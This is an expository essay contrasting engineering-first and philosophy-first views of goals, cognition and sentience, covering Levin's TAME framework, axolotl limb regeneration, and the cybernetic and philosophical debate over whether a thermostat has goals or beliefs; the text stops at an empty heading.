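# Engineering-first and philosophy-first approaches to theories of sentience and cognition

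## What do the two approaches disagree about?

The two approaches disagree about how to judge claims about minds, such as the claim that a cell, a worm or a thermostat has goals. Engineering-first researchers treat such a claim as a hypothesis, which stands if it helps people predict and control the system and discover new things with it. Philosophy-first researchers hold that other considerations, such as what the word "goal" means or what an experience is, limit what any experiment could show. Biologists have argued about purpose in living things since Aristotle, and the argument has become livelier in recent years because some of them now describe cells, tissues and even gene networks in terms psychologists use for animals, such as memory, learning and preference.

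### One limb, two descriptions

Wherever a salamander's leg is cut off, the cells at the stump rebuild the missing part and then stop. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University and a leading advocate of the engineering-first approach, sees this as the pursuit of a goal. In *Bioelectric networks* (2023) he writes that no single cell knows what a finger is, or how many a salamander should have, but that the tissue as a whole has a setpoint. A setpoint is the value that a control system works to keep, which in this case is a complete limb. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) describes the process as a loop in which the cells test the state of the limb, act on it, and stop when it is right. "Goal" here means a state that a system returns to after a disturbance by correcting its own errors, and does not imply awareness.

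The psychological vocabulary extends beyond goals. An axolotl (a salamander common in laboratories) eventually stops regrowing a limb after repeated amputations. Levin describes the tissue as habituating, a psychological term for responding less to a repeated stimulus, and then as giving up.

The same regrowth can be described chemically, without reference to a goal. Otsuki, Plattner and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular basis of positional memory in limb regeneration*, worked out how cells on the little-finger side of an axolotl's limb retain their identity. From the embryonic stage onward, these cells keep making a small amount of Hand2, a protein that switches on other genes. After an amputation, Hand2 prepares them to release a signal, Shh. Cells from the thumb side release another signal, Fgf8, and the two signals sustain each other and drive the growth. Shh also raises the level of Hand2.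 When the limb is complete, Shh disappears but a little Hand2 remains, which prepares the cells to respond to another injury.

Critics of goal language think the mechanism is the actual explanation and talk of goals is shorthand for it. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that talk of an organism's decisions is only "a convenient and compact way of referring" to a mechanism. Bourrat and Barron take a milder view in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (2026). They accept goal language as a compact description, which they call a teleonomic explanation. For example, "the heart is for pumping blood" says in one line what would otherwise take a book on fluids, muscle and nerves. But they think a tissue is a poor candidate for having its own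 goal, since it generally survives only when correctly joined to the rest of a body. On their view, if anything in this case has a goal, it is the salamander.

Both sides accept the chemistry. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, say that some physical mechanism will underlie every case of goal-directed activity, in people as much as in tissues, and that they expect no result to conflict with molecular biology. But the chemical account has gaps. The loop that Otsuki and colleagues found concerns which side of the limb a cell belongs to, and does not explain how the new limb reaches the right size. *Neural control of growth and size in the axolotl limb regenerate* (2021) reported that very little was known about the late stages, when the limb grows into proportion with the body. An earlier review of flatworms, *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*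 (2016), concluded that a list of the necessary genes and their interactions would not be enough to build a robot that could repair itself as these worms do. Such gaps favour neither side, because an engineer can take them as a reason to look for a stored target that the cells use, while a critic can take them as mechanisms that nobody has found yet.

### What the words mean

The two approaches disagree partly about how broadly to define cognition, meaning the processes between sensing and acting, such as memory, learning and problem-solving. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025) sets out the traditional sense, in which cognition involves forming and manipulating internal representations of the world, and many writers assume that it needs a nervous system. Levin (2022) uses a wider sense in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, which introduced the TAME framework.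 There, cognition includes any computation between perception and action that lets a system draw on its past or anticipate its future, rather than only react to the present. The narrow sense almost settles the salamander case before anyone examines it, while under the wide sense it still has to be settled by experiment.

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel like something, such as pain or pleasure. The definitions of cognition and sentience don't guarantee that the two occur together, and writers on the engineering side often treat them separately. *Collective intelligence* (2024), a review that applies cognitive terms to groups of cells, explicitly makes no claim about first-person experience. Saying that limb tissue has a goal therefore doesn't imply that it suffers when the limb is cut.

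The standards of success are prediction, control, explanation and fecundity. Predicting a system means saying correctly in advance what it will do, controlling it means bringing it into a state of one's choosing, and explaining it means saying why it behaves as it does, usually by giving the mechanism. Fecundity is the power of a way of thinking to lead to new experiments and discoveries, rather than explain existing results. Levin and Resnik give fecundity the most weight because once someone has made a discovery, it is easy to tell a molecular story that fits it. They also admit that fecundity has the drawback of taking decades to show.

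### Predicting, controlling and explaining

Prediction, control and explanation are separable, though people often speak of them as if they always occurred together. Astronomers predict eclipses to the second but control none of them. Animal trainers control a great deal but may explain very little. Levin gives the example of teaching a pigeon to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts. Someone who tried to do this neuron by neuron would have to read the visual signals out of the bird's brain, sort them, and then drive the right cells to make it walk to a button and peck. Nobody can do that, but anyone with patience can train the pigeon with rewards, and people trained animals for millennia without knowing how a brain works.

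Research on limb regeneration shows that prediction, control and explanation can be achieved separately. Surgeons knew that a limb assembled from two thumb-side halves, or from two little-finger-side halves, would not regenerate, and that grafting little-finger-side skin onto a thumb-side wound with a nerve supply could make an extra limb grow. They could therefore predict the outcome, and to some extent produce it, without knowing the molecular basis of the cells' identity. Otsuki and colleagues then supplied a large part of the explanation. In two sets of grafts, with six per group, normal skin produced three extra limbs in the first set and five in the second, while skin with a disabled *Hand2* gene produced none in either. The explanation also brought a new kind of control. Brief exposure to Shh during regeneration made thumb-side cells behave permanently like little-finger-side cells.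 The reverse conversion was harder, so even a good explanation did not bring equal control in both directions.

A model can also predict human behaviour well while leaving open how the mind produces it. Sprevak (2016), in *Philosophy of the psychological and cognitive sciences*, discusses an experiment in which people used sight and touch together to judge which of two ridges was taller. A model that treats each sense as supplying a range of estimates with probabilities attached, and combines the two by the rules of probability, predicted their answers well. This does not show that the brain performs the same calculation, because a lookup table that lists an answer for every possible input could in the limit produce the same behaviour.

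Saying that "the tissue has a goal" might help people predict regrowth or decide where to intervene, and still explain nothing. Bourrat and Barron can accept that the phrase is useful in this way, and they do say that starting from the idea of a goal "can be fecund". The two approaches disagree about whether enough success in prediction and intervention justifies any further claim.

### Four kinds of philosophical prior

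A philosophical prior is a commitment about minds that someone holds before an experiment and uses to interpret the result. Objections to describing cells as having goals draw on four kinds of philosophical priors.

- Rules about the meaning of words: DiFrisco argues in Quanta Magazine that "agency" gets its meaning from the way people talk about one another's intentions, beliefs and deliberations, so it is unclear how to apply it where those are absent.
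- Judgements about obvious cases: many people find it absurd that a thermostat could have preferences, and count it against a theory if the theory implies that one does.
- Definitions of cognition: a philosopher who reserves the word for mental states with a particular kind of representation can exclude bacteria without examining any.
- Metaphysical premises about experience: if a complete account of physical processing would still leave open why any experience accompanies it, which is the philosopher David Chalmers's "hard problem", then control over a system cannot by itself show that the system feels anything.

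The four respond to evidence differently. Word usage shifts all the time, and Otsuki and colleagues put "positional memory" in their title without suggesting that a limb recalls its past. Definitions can prove unhelpful. In *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025) compare the search for a "mark of the cognitive", a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for cognition, to fighting the hydra, because each proposed answer raises more questions of the same form. They prefer to ask how far back in evolution particular capacities, such as learning, can be traced. A judgement about an obvious case can change when the case stops looking obvious. The premise about experience is the hardest to change by experiment, because it concerns something that outside measurement might miss.

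Levin also rejects that last premise, or at least the confidence behind it. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* (2025), he quotes Chalmers's remark that it seems "objectively unreasonable" for physical processing to give rise to an inner life, and replies that nobody has well-calibrated intuitions about what is reasonable here. This is a fair challenge to Chalmers's intuition, but it doesn't provide a test for experience.

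### Labels for tendencies

The terms "engineering-first" and "philosophy-first" describe tendencies, and they fit some people better than others. Levin would accept the first. He proposes "an engineering (writ large) approach" in the same essay, and he and Resnik write that "ours is a pragmatist claim", by which they mean that they judge mental terms by the practical difference they make in experiments. Few philosophers would call themselves philosophy-first. Most would say that they, like scientists, are asking what an experiment shows. Sprevak likewise says that in his own field, philosophers and other researchers share the work of interpreting theories and clarifying concepts.

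The engineers also often argue from concepts. Levin devotes a section to TAME's philosophical foundations, the most important of which is gradualism, the view that no sharp line separates true cognition from mere physics. He supports it with facts about evolution and with hybrids of living and engineered parts, but the central step is the conceptual argument that parents without any true cognition could not plausibly have had offspring with it. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis Ciure and Levin, 2025) suggests a mark of the cognitive, which is how efficiently a living system searches through the possibilities open to it. Levin and Resnik also rely on a condition when they deny that all matter is intelligent. A system must be able to keep working towards a goal despite difficulties and to reach it from different starting points, and a chunk of granite can do neither.

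Critics also cite experiments. In *Biological agency* (2025), DiFrisco and Richard Gawne reject the idea that mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain agency, calling it theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. Bourrat and Barron appeal to skin grafts, which die without a blood supply, and to honey bee colonies, which do well after beekeepers move them. Other researchers fit neither camp. The biologist Sonia Sultan told Quanta Magazine that the agency of organisms can be verified empirically and involves neither conscious desire nor intention. *Biology Needs Philosophy, But What Philosophy?* (2026) argues more generally that every biological investigation has a conceptual framework, which usually goes unacknowledged. If so, every researcher starts with priors, and it is useful to ask which ones a given researcher would give up, and in response to what.

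### Three questions that run through the dispute

What counts as evidence for a mind? Who bears the burden of proof? Do cognition and sentience need the same method?

Levin and Resnik hold that a claim that a process is purposeful must be tested by disturbing the process and finding out whether it can solve the problem. They don't accept a complicated or purposeful appearance as evidence. By the same rule, they say, nobody may dismiss such a claim by pointing to ordinary usage. DiFrisco holds that nobody can test whether an organism devises its own goals unless it can report its mental states. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha draws a related distinction between organisms that really are agents and those that only behave as if they were. If a further regeneration experiment succeeded in redirecting the limb, Levin could count the result as support, while DiFrisco could accept every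 measurement and still interpret the result as purely mechanistic.

The burden of proof has traditionally fallen on whoever attributes a mind. Morgan's Canon, a rule from the study of animal behaviour, tells researchers not to credit a creature with a higher mental capacity when a lower one accounts for what it does. Levin thinks this is one-sided, because failing to recognise a capacity is also an error, and it can cause medicine to miss a treatment or lead people to mistreat a being that deserves better. He wants no default in either direction, and he denies that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because a theory of its knowledge would add nothing to thermodynamics. Bourrat and Barron reply with cases where talk of purposes misled biologists. For example, researchers once assumed that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen, and so overlooked how much the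 workers collectively control her. The examples on both sides suggest that either default can lead to serious mistakes.

The engineering side claims least about whether sentience needs a method of its own. TAME ties sentience to goal-directed activity, but Levin says that outside observers can detect only some aspects of it. He and Resnik believe that experience emerges somewhere along the spectrum of intelligence, but say they have no clear view of why or how. A person can therefore consistently accept laboratory success as the test for cognition but not for sentience. Someone who thinks that feeling grows out of the pursuit of goals will expect evidence about goal pursuit to bear on feeling, and would need to explain how.

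## Can a thermostat have goals?

A thermostat is one of the simplest machines with a goal in the control sense, meaning that it corrects its own errors to return a room to a set temperature after a disturbance. Philosophers and engineers have argued since the 1940s about whether such machines have goals in any fuller sense. The thermostat is a useful case because both sides already know how every part of it works, so more facts about the device would not settle the disagreement. A new experiment might settle a similar disagreement about a regrowing limb.

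### Four tests

Take a thermostat with a setpoint of 20 °C. It has a temperature sensor, a dial, and a switch that controls a heater. The switch turns the heater on when the sensor reads below 19.5 °C and off when it reads above 20.5 °C. Between those values, the heater stays as it was.

Suppose the room starts at 18 °C. The heater comes on and runs until the room reaches 20.5 °C. It then stays off until the room cools to 19.5 °C, when it comes on again. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the heater from switching on and off every few seconds.

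We can predict what this device will do from a mechanical description or a goal description. The mechanical description follows the chain from sensor to switch to heater. The goal description leaves out the chain and treats the thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20 °C. The table compares the two descriptions in four tests on a cold day and adds what a person with the same goal might do.

| Test | Mechanical description | Goal description | A person with the same goal |
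|---|---|---|---|
| Open a window | The sensor cools faster, so the heater runs for more of the time | It will make up for the lost heat | Shuts the window |
| Turn the dial to 23 °C | The thresholds move to 22.5 °C and 23.5 °C | It will now aim for 23 °C | Asks why, and may turn the dial back |
| Disable the heater | The switch goes to "on" at 19.5 °C and stays there while the room cools | It will keep trying, perhaps in some other way | Looks for the fault or borrows another heater |
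| Hold the sensor in ice | The sensor reads about 0 °C, so the heater never stops and the room overheats | It will stop heating at about 20 °C | Feels the heat and takes the sensor out of the ice |

The two descriptions agree about the window and the dial, and the goal description is quicker to use and works for someone who has never seen the inside of a thermostat. The mechanical description gives more detail. Combined with figures for the heater's power and the heat lost through the window, it can show that the room will never reach 20 °C.

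Once the heater is disabled, saying that the thermostat is "trying" to reach a set temperature is misleading. "Trying" suggests that a system will look for another method when one fails, and this thermostat has no other method to use.

With the sensor in ice, the heater keeps running even when the room is at 25 °C, so the goal description is wrong. One repair is to say that the thermostat's goal was always to keep its sensor, rather than the room, at 20 °C. The other is to keep the original goal and add a mistaken "belief" that the room is freezing. Both repairs correctly predict that the heater will keep running, so the test can't be used to choose between them.

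### Purpose as negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) makes the classic case that a thermostat can have goals. This short paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between an actual state and an intended one.

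"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) considers only an object's inputs and outputs, not what is inside it. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the object's present distance from the goal determines what it does next. For the thermostat, that distance is the error *e* = 20 − *T*, where *T* is the sensor's reading in degrees. The heater comes on when *e* is greater than 0.5 and goes off when *e* is less than −0.5.

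Many machines fail this test. A clock is built for a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target passes, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines intrinsically purposeful. They don't discuss thermostats, but a thermostat meets the same conditions. It would rank low in their classification, which also grades behaviour by how far it involves prediction. A cat runs to where the mouse will be, while a thermostat, like an amoeba following a stimulus, responds only to present conditions.

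Purpose had fallen into disrepute largely because it seemed to require a later event to cause an earlier one, as if the warm room at noon made the heater come on at eleven. Defining purpose in terms of feedback avoids this problem, because the heater comes on in response to the gap at eleven between the room's temperature and the thermostat's setting.

The comparison with machines also led to a hypothesis about the brain. A feedback machine that corrects too strongly overshoots in one direction, then further in the other, and swings more and more widely. When patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, lift a glass of water, their hand similarly swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. This is an early example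 of the fecundity that engineering-first researchers value, since the comparison produced a claim that physiologists could test.

### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked almost every step of the 1943 paper's argument. He pointed out that the paper defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, a definition that applies even to an object that stays still while other things move around it. He also noted that the paper never explains the "correlation" an object is supposed to reach with its goal. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and nearly everything ends up in some relationship with something.

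A deeper objection is that it may be impossible to identify a machine's goal without tacitly relying on its users' purposes. A thermostat regularly keeps the room near 20 °C, keeps its own sensor near 20 °C, burns gas and wears out its switch. People pick out the first effect as the goal because it is what they bought the thermostat for. Feedback narrows the choice, since the thermostat corrects departures from 20 °C but does nothing to correct a low gas bill. But feedback doesn't settle whether the goal concerns the room or the sensor. When the ice test makes their temperatures differ, the thermostat keeps correcting the sensor's temperature even though this moves the room away from 20 °C.

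Taylor also objected that people pursue things that don't exist. Someone can search a drawer for matches when there are none in the house, or spend a lifetime looking for the fountain of youth. These searches are obviously purposeful, but they have no goal if a goal is a relation to another object whose signals must guide the behaviour. This is a serious problem for the torpedo example, because a torpedo needs a target to home in on. It is less serious for the thermostat. When the room is at 18 °C, there is no 20 °C room to send out signals, and the thermostat works from a value stored in the position of its dial. It can therefore aim at a state that never comes about, as it does when the heater is too weak for the house. But it can aim only at temperatures on its dial, and the stored value doesn't explain how a system could look for a thing that has never existed.

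Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They asked readers to imagine a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. If the car does exactly the same thing whether a human driver or an automatic mechanism is steering, they argued, the analysis of its behaviour should be the same too. This is a good argument as long as the behaviour really is the same. But a human driver could also set out after a man who, unknown to the driver, left the country yesterday, and Taylor's point was that purpose covers such cases too. He tied purpose to desires and beliefs, which can concern things that are not there.

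### Marbles, pendulums and compasses

In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener also widened their definition to include some passive behaviour, such as the swing of a compass needle. This concession weakened their position, because many simple objects return to a resting state when something disturbs them.

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau discusses two signs of a goal-directed system that the philosopher Ernest Nagel had named. Such a system is persistent, meaning that it makes up for disturbances, and plastic, meaning that it can reach its goal from different starting points or along different paths. A marble in a bowl has both properties, since it rolls back to the bottom when pushed up the side in any direction. A pendulum has them too, but hardly anyone thinks that either object has a goal.

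Nagel added a condition about independent variables to exclude such cases. Okasha (2022) calls this condition "somewhat obscure" in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Bedau tries several versions of it and finds a counterexample to each. If a goal-directed system needs at least two independent forces that restore it, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies once someone puts a magnet underneath. If the balance instead has to depend on how the parts are put together, so that it disappears when someone dismantles the system, the marble qualifies, because it stops returning to the bottom if someone smashes the bowl. Bedau concludes that trying to define goals in purely descriptive terms, without reference to value, is a mistake.

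The 1943 definition dealt with the marble better than Nagel's did. The marble's behaviour is passive because it rolls back on the energy that the finger gave it, while the heating system draws on its own supply of fuel or electricity, not on energy from whoever opened the window. Rosenblueth and Wiener could no longer rely on this distinction once they counted the compass needle as purposeful. They could also have pointed out that a thermostat has a separate part that measures the temperature, so ice held against that part can make it turn on the heating in a warm room. A marble can't be misled in this way because nothing in it measures where the bottom of the bowl is.

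### Three beliefs

Saying that a thermostat can be fooled suggests that it has something like beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) defended ascribing beliefs to machines by treating legitimacy and usefulness as separate questions. The ascription is legitimate, he wrote, when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict what it will do, or repair it.

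He thought it was legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat but hardly useful, since anyone can understand the device without doing so. He admitted that he insisted on the legitimacy partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy. Ascribing beliefs is most useful for systems whose structure people know very incompletely, but a thermostat is simple enough to show exactly what the ascription involves.

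McCarthy gives the thermostat three possible beliefs: the room is too cold (a reading below 19.5 °C in the example above), too hot (above 20.5 °C), or OK (in between). He also gives it one goal, "The room should be OK". He gives it no opinions about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. The thermostat does not have to understand the concept of cold, because the words belong to the language of the people describing it.

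Without some restriction, anyone could ascribe any belief to anything. McCarthy writes *B*(*s*, *p*) for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*, and sets standards for judging a whole pattern of such claims at once. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and change in a reasonable way as new observations come in. Together with the machine's goals, they should account for what it does. If two patterns account for the behaviour equally well, and one ascribes only some of the beliefs that the other does, the one with fewer beliefs is better. By these standards, a stone that never changes or does anything has no beliefs.

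Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat has one practical advantage over describing its parts, because the beliefs stay the same from model to model. One thermostat may contain a metal strip that bends as it warms and another an electronic chip, but both have the same three beliefs. The ascription can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken; the controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. For the same reason, he would still say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut knows whether the room is too cold, since the repairer can then leave the sensor alone and look at the wiring.

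McCarthy's definition of legitimacy is easier to challenge than his examples of usefulness. It requires that ascribing a belief to a machine express "the same information" as ascribing it to a person. If someone says that Anna believes the room is too cold, listeners learn that she may close the window, complain, put on a sweater or lie about it to save money, but if the same is said of a thermostat, they learn that a switch is on. This is not obviously the same information. McCarthy wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and refused in advance to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X". That seems fair if X is love or a sense of humour, but less convincing if X is closing the window, because many philosophers think that a belief is partly made up of its connections to other beliefs and to a range of possible actions.

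### Searle's datum

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, took the thermostat as a reason to reject the whole approach. His "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) is best known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling symbols that he doesn't understand. The same paper contains a shorter argument against McCarthy:

1. The study of the mind starts from certain facts, and one of them is that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't.
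2. If a theory of the mind denies such a fact, the theory is false.
3. McCarthy's theory implies that thermostats have beliefs.
4. Therefore McCarthy's theory is false.

The argument is valid, and McCarthy accepts the third premise, so whether it succeeds depends on whether the first premise states a fact. Searle supports that premise by asking readers to consider seriously what it would take for the metal object on the wall to have real beliefs, which could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. He adds that a theory of mind should explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers. If thermostats have beliefs, he argues, then mind is everywhere and the theory has nothing left to explain.

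McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, denied that he had ascribed minds to everything. His standards don't imply that telephones, light switches and calculators have beliefs. They allow ascribing beliefs only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about a system, which is sometimes true of thermostats. For example, in a reversal of the ice test, an adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. Because the child already understands fooling and thinking, the child can immediately and correctly predict what the candle will do.

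He also compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to count no objects or one, but a system that began at 2 would be awkward, so mathematicians include 0 and 1 to make the rules hold in the simplest cases too. In the same way, a formal theory of belief should cover simple believers as well as interesting ones.

McCarthy's comparison with numbers explains why a theorist would want to include thermostats, and it has a historical precedent. Euclid defined a number as a multitude of units, which left out 1. Later mathematicians extended the word to include 1, and nobody accuses them of getting a fact about 1 wrong. They were free to extend it because a number is whatever plays the right part in arithmetic. If a belief is likewise whatever plays the right part in explaining behaviour, McCarthy is free to extend "belief" to thermostats. Searle, however, thinks that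 a belief is a real state, which brains produce through their particular causal powers. On that view, extending the word to thermostats for convenience would be more like counting mushrooms as plants to simplify a garden catalogue.

The weak point in Searle's argument is that it treats its first premise as data. Confident judgements about minds can be wrong, as when some of Descartes's followers were sure that dogs feel no pain. Searle could rightly reply that the thermostat is a far clearer case, but his argument gives no way to tell which confident judgements are facts that a theory must respect and which are habits that it may correct.

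### Adding to the thermostat

In "True Believers" (1981), Daniel Dennett asked what one would have to add to a thermostat for it to have beliefs. He held that a system has beliefs if an observer can reliably predict its behavior from the intentional stance, that is, by treating it as an agent that acts rationally on its beliefs and desires.

He began by pointing out that a simple thermostat's controller has no particular connection with heat. The same controller could regulate the water level in a tank if attached to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if attached to a speedometer and an engine. So it is generous to say that its state means "the room is too cold", when all we can say is that something is too low and that the device will act to raise it.

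Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat more connections to the world. It gets an eye that can recognise people huddled together and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. It learns enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checks the seals around the windows. Each addition gives its internal states more to do and leaves fewer other jobs that the same controller could perform. The final version would not work in a water tank, for example. Dennett argued that by then it is reasonable to say that its states are about heat and about the particular room it is in.

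This machine gives different results on the four tests. It can find the open window and ask someone to shut it. If the heater fails, it can order a repair. If its sensor is in ice, it can see people in the room taking off their sweaters and conclude that the sensor is wrong. In each case it does roughly what the table lists for a person.

Dennett saw no magic moment in this series of additions at which the thermostat turns into something that really represents the world. The first extra source of information about the temperature seems more important than the other additions, though. A thermostat with a single sensor can be wrong only from an outside observer's point of view, but one with a second source can detect a conflict and discount one of the readings, so the difference between how things are and how they seem has an effect inside the machine. McCarthy wanted a similar improvement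 for his own house, a system that could detect whether its actions had succeeded and adapt when they failed. But an engineer could build up even this ability to detect errors in small steps, starting with a circuit that only ignores impossible readings.

The series shows that anyone who attributes beliefs to the last machine but not to the first should be able to say which additions matter, and why. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that the first thermostat had beliefs, just as a man who goes bald one hair at a time wasn't bald to begin with. The series wouldn't persuade Searle either. In the same paper, he considered a computer with cameras and motors and thought these would only give it more symbols it didn't understand.

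### Current positions

Levin and Resnik call a home thermostat an agent because it acts to regulate the temperature. In their view, a system has a goal whenever the tools of a goal-based science, such as control theory, work well on it, whether or not the system thinks about the goal. They list more than two dozen characteristics of intelligence, from persistence and plasticity up to morality. The thermostat has the first two, a minimum that granite does not meet. It is near the bottom of TAME's axis of persuadability, which orders systems by the kind of intervention that works best on them.

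Levin and Resnik use the same two properties as Nagel, but their account probably excludes the marble. They define plasticity so that a system's goal must also be open to change, as a thermostat's is when someone turns the dial. They add that a significant agent takes measurements, compares them with a setpoint and tries to reduce the error, and a marble takes no measurements. Their general definition of intelligence, taken from the psychologist William James, is the capacity to reach the same goal by different means. A thermostat is harder to fit under this definition, because one with a single heater has only one means.

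Levin also warns against attributing hopes and dreams to a thermostat. By his own method, they are unwarranted because they would add nothing to what we can already predict from the setpoint and the sensor. The same reasoning could count against calling the thermostat an agent. Levin and Resnik concede that causal roles may best explain simple regulation, without reference to agency or intelligence. This brings them close to McCarthy's position that goal language is permissible for thermostats but is of little use.

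Bourrat and Barron use a different test, self-maintenance. Something passes if it can be moved elsewhere in its normal environment and still keep itself going and reproduce, and whatever passes is a candidate for having goals. Most animals and free-living cells pass. A human gene fails because it needs a precise position among the cell's copying machinery. Some stretches of DNA, called autonomous retrotransposons, pass because they carry the instructions for the proteins that copy them from one part of the genome to another. Limb tissue generally fails, so any goal in the regrowing limb would belong to the salamander.

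Bourrat and Barron propose this test for biological systems only, so applying it to a thermostat is an extension. A thermostat lying on the kitchen table fails the test fairly clearly, because it heats nothing, repairs nothing and makes no more thermostats. It would be like the heart, which they think is a poor candidate for having a goal, even though it is convenient to say what a heart is for. By analogy, the thermostat is for keeping the room at 20 °C, but the people who live there have the goal.

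The extension also shows how much the definitions differ. The self-maintenance test covers only the goals of survival and reproduction, while the cybernetic definition covers any state that a system corrects its errors to reach. The torpedo, Rosenblueth and colleagues' example of intrinsic purpose, meets the cybernetic definition even though it destroys itself when it succeeds.

### Words, facts and method

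Much of this disagreement is about what "goal" means. In the control sense, a thermostat has a goal, and no philosopher in the dispute denies that it corrects errors. If a goal requires a desire, or has to serve the system's own survival, a thermostat has none, and Levin and Resnik don't claim otherwise. Using a separate word for each sense would remove this part of the dispute, but neither side is keen to do so because it would also remove the suggestion that a thermostat's goal and a person's goal differ only in degree.

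Almost nobody disputes the facts about the thermostat, and Searle and McCarthy would make the same prediction in all four tests. The open factual questions concern other systems, such as whether a regenerating limb has more than one source of information about its own shape, and whether it uses another method when someone blocks the usual one. Experimenters can answer these questions, and researchers have also proposed numerical measures of how much a goal description adds to a mechanical one. A further question is whether human beliefs are the thermostat's states with far more connections, as Dennett thought, or depend on something that no number of connections would supply. Chalmers has taken seriously the possibility that a thermostat could feel something, but that is a separate question because none of these definitions of a goal involves experience.

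The dispute about method is the hardest to resolve, because it concerns whether a confident judgement about a case can refute a theory. Searle thinks it can. Okasha finds the same reliance on such judgements in older work on goals in biology, where Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr assumed they knew which processes were goal-directed and tested their definitions against those cases. Okasha doubts that they were entitled to this assumption, since people may be projecting goals onto nature.

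The engineering side relies on such judgements too. McCarthy calls a pattern of beliefs "good" when it agrees with people's ideas of what the machine would believe, and says it would be bad if his standards allowed results that differed widely from intuition. But he denies that the stone has beliefs because ascribing them would not help anyone explain what it does, and a discovery could overturn that reason. Searle's argument does not allow for a similar discovery about the thermostat.

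## How does the engineering approach decide what has a mind?

Levin's TAME framework treats the question of whether something has a mind as a question about how best to predict and change what it does. Newton's laws are enough to predict where a bowling ball will go from the top of a hill, but they are little use for a live mouse placed there, because its route depends on what it is looking for and where it expects to find it. An experimenter who follows TAME tries different methods on a system, from rewiring it to reasoning with it, and finds out which works best for the least knowledge and effort. The result is a matter of degree, so Levin asks how much mind a system has and what kind.

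### The procedure

Levin doesn't number the steps, but they have a natural order:

1. Choose a system and a kind of problem that it might be solving. A group of cells may be bad at moving around but good at restoring a shape.
2. Propose a kind of intervention, such as rewiring, changing a setpoint, training or argument, and predict what it will do.
3. Intervene, preferably in circumstances that are new to the system.
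4. Compare the prediction and control gained with the effort and knowledge put in, and do the same for rival interventions.

Levin applies this approach to gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes whose products switch one another on and off. He proposes trying to train such a network, whereas biologists usually assume they can change it only by altering its hardware, for example by adding or removing genes. Suppose one drug changes the activity of a gene and a second drug does not. The experimenter gives both drugs together several times, then gives the second alone. If the network has learned to associate them, the second drug will now change the gene's activity, much as the sound of a bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate. If the second drug still does nothing after many pairings, the experimenter has no reason to call the network a learner and can go back to altering its hardware.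 Computer models of biological networks have shown this kind of associative learning. If it also works in patients, doctors might improve a treatment by changing the timing of doses, without gene therapy.

Levin describes the final comparison as a ratio of prediction and control to effort and knowledge. The ratio is informal and has no unit for comparing a month of training with a year of molecular biology. Levin and Resnik recommend it because it can be judged sooner than fecundity. They cite a frog's leg that regrew over a year and a half after a one-day treatment, a large result from a small intervention. A fair comparison would also have to count the years of research that went into finding the treatment and its rivals.

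It is not always obvious which kind of intervention an experimenter has used. Levin's group often changes how tissues grow with drugs that act on ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms in and out of cells, which looks like rewiring. Levin responds in Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* that different channels and ions can give the same result as long as the voltage comes out right. The experimenters therefore choose a drug for its effect on the pattern of voltages. He compares this to programming a computer, where a programmer has to press physical keys, but knowing how the keys work doesn't tell anyone which ones to press. On this view, every intervention is physical, so the kind of intervention depends on the knowledge the experimenter used to choose it.

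### The axis of persuadability

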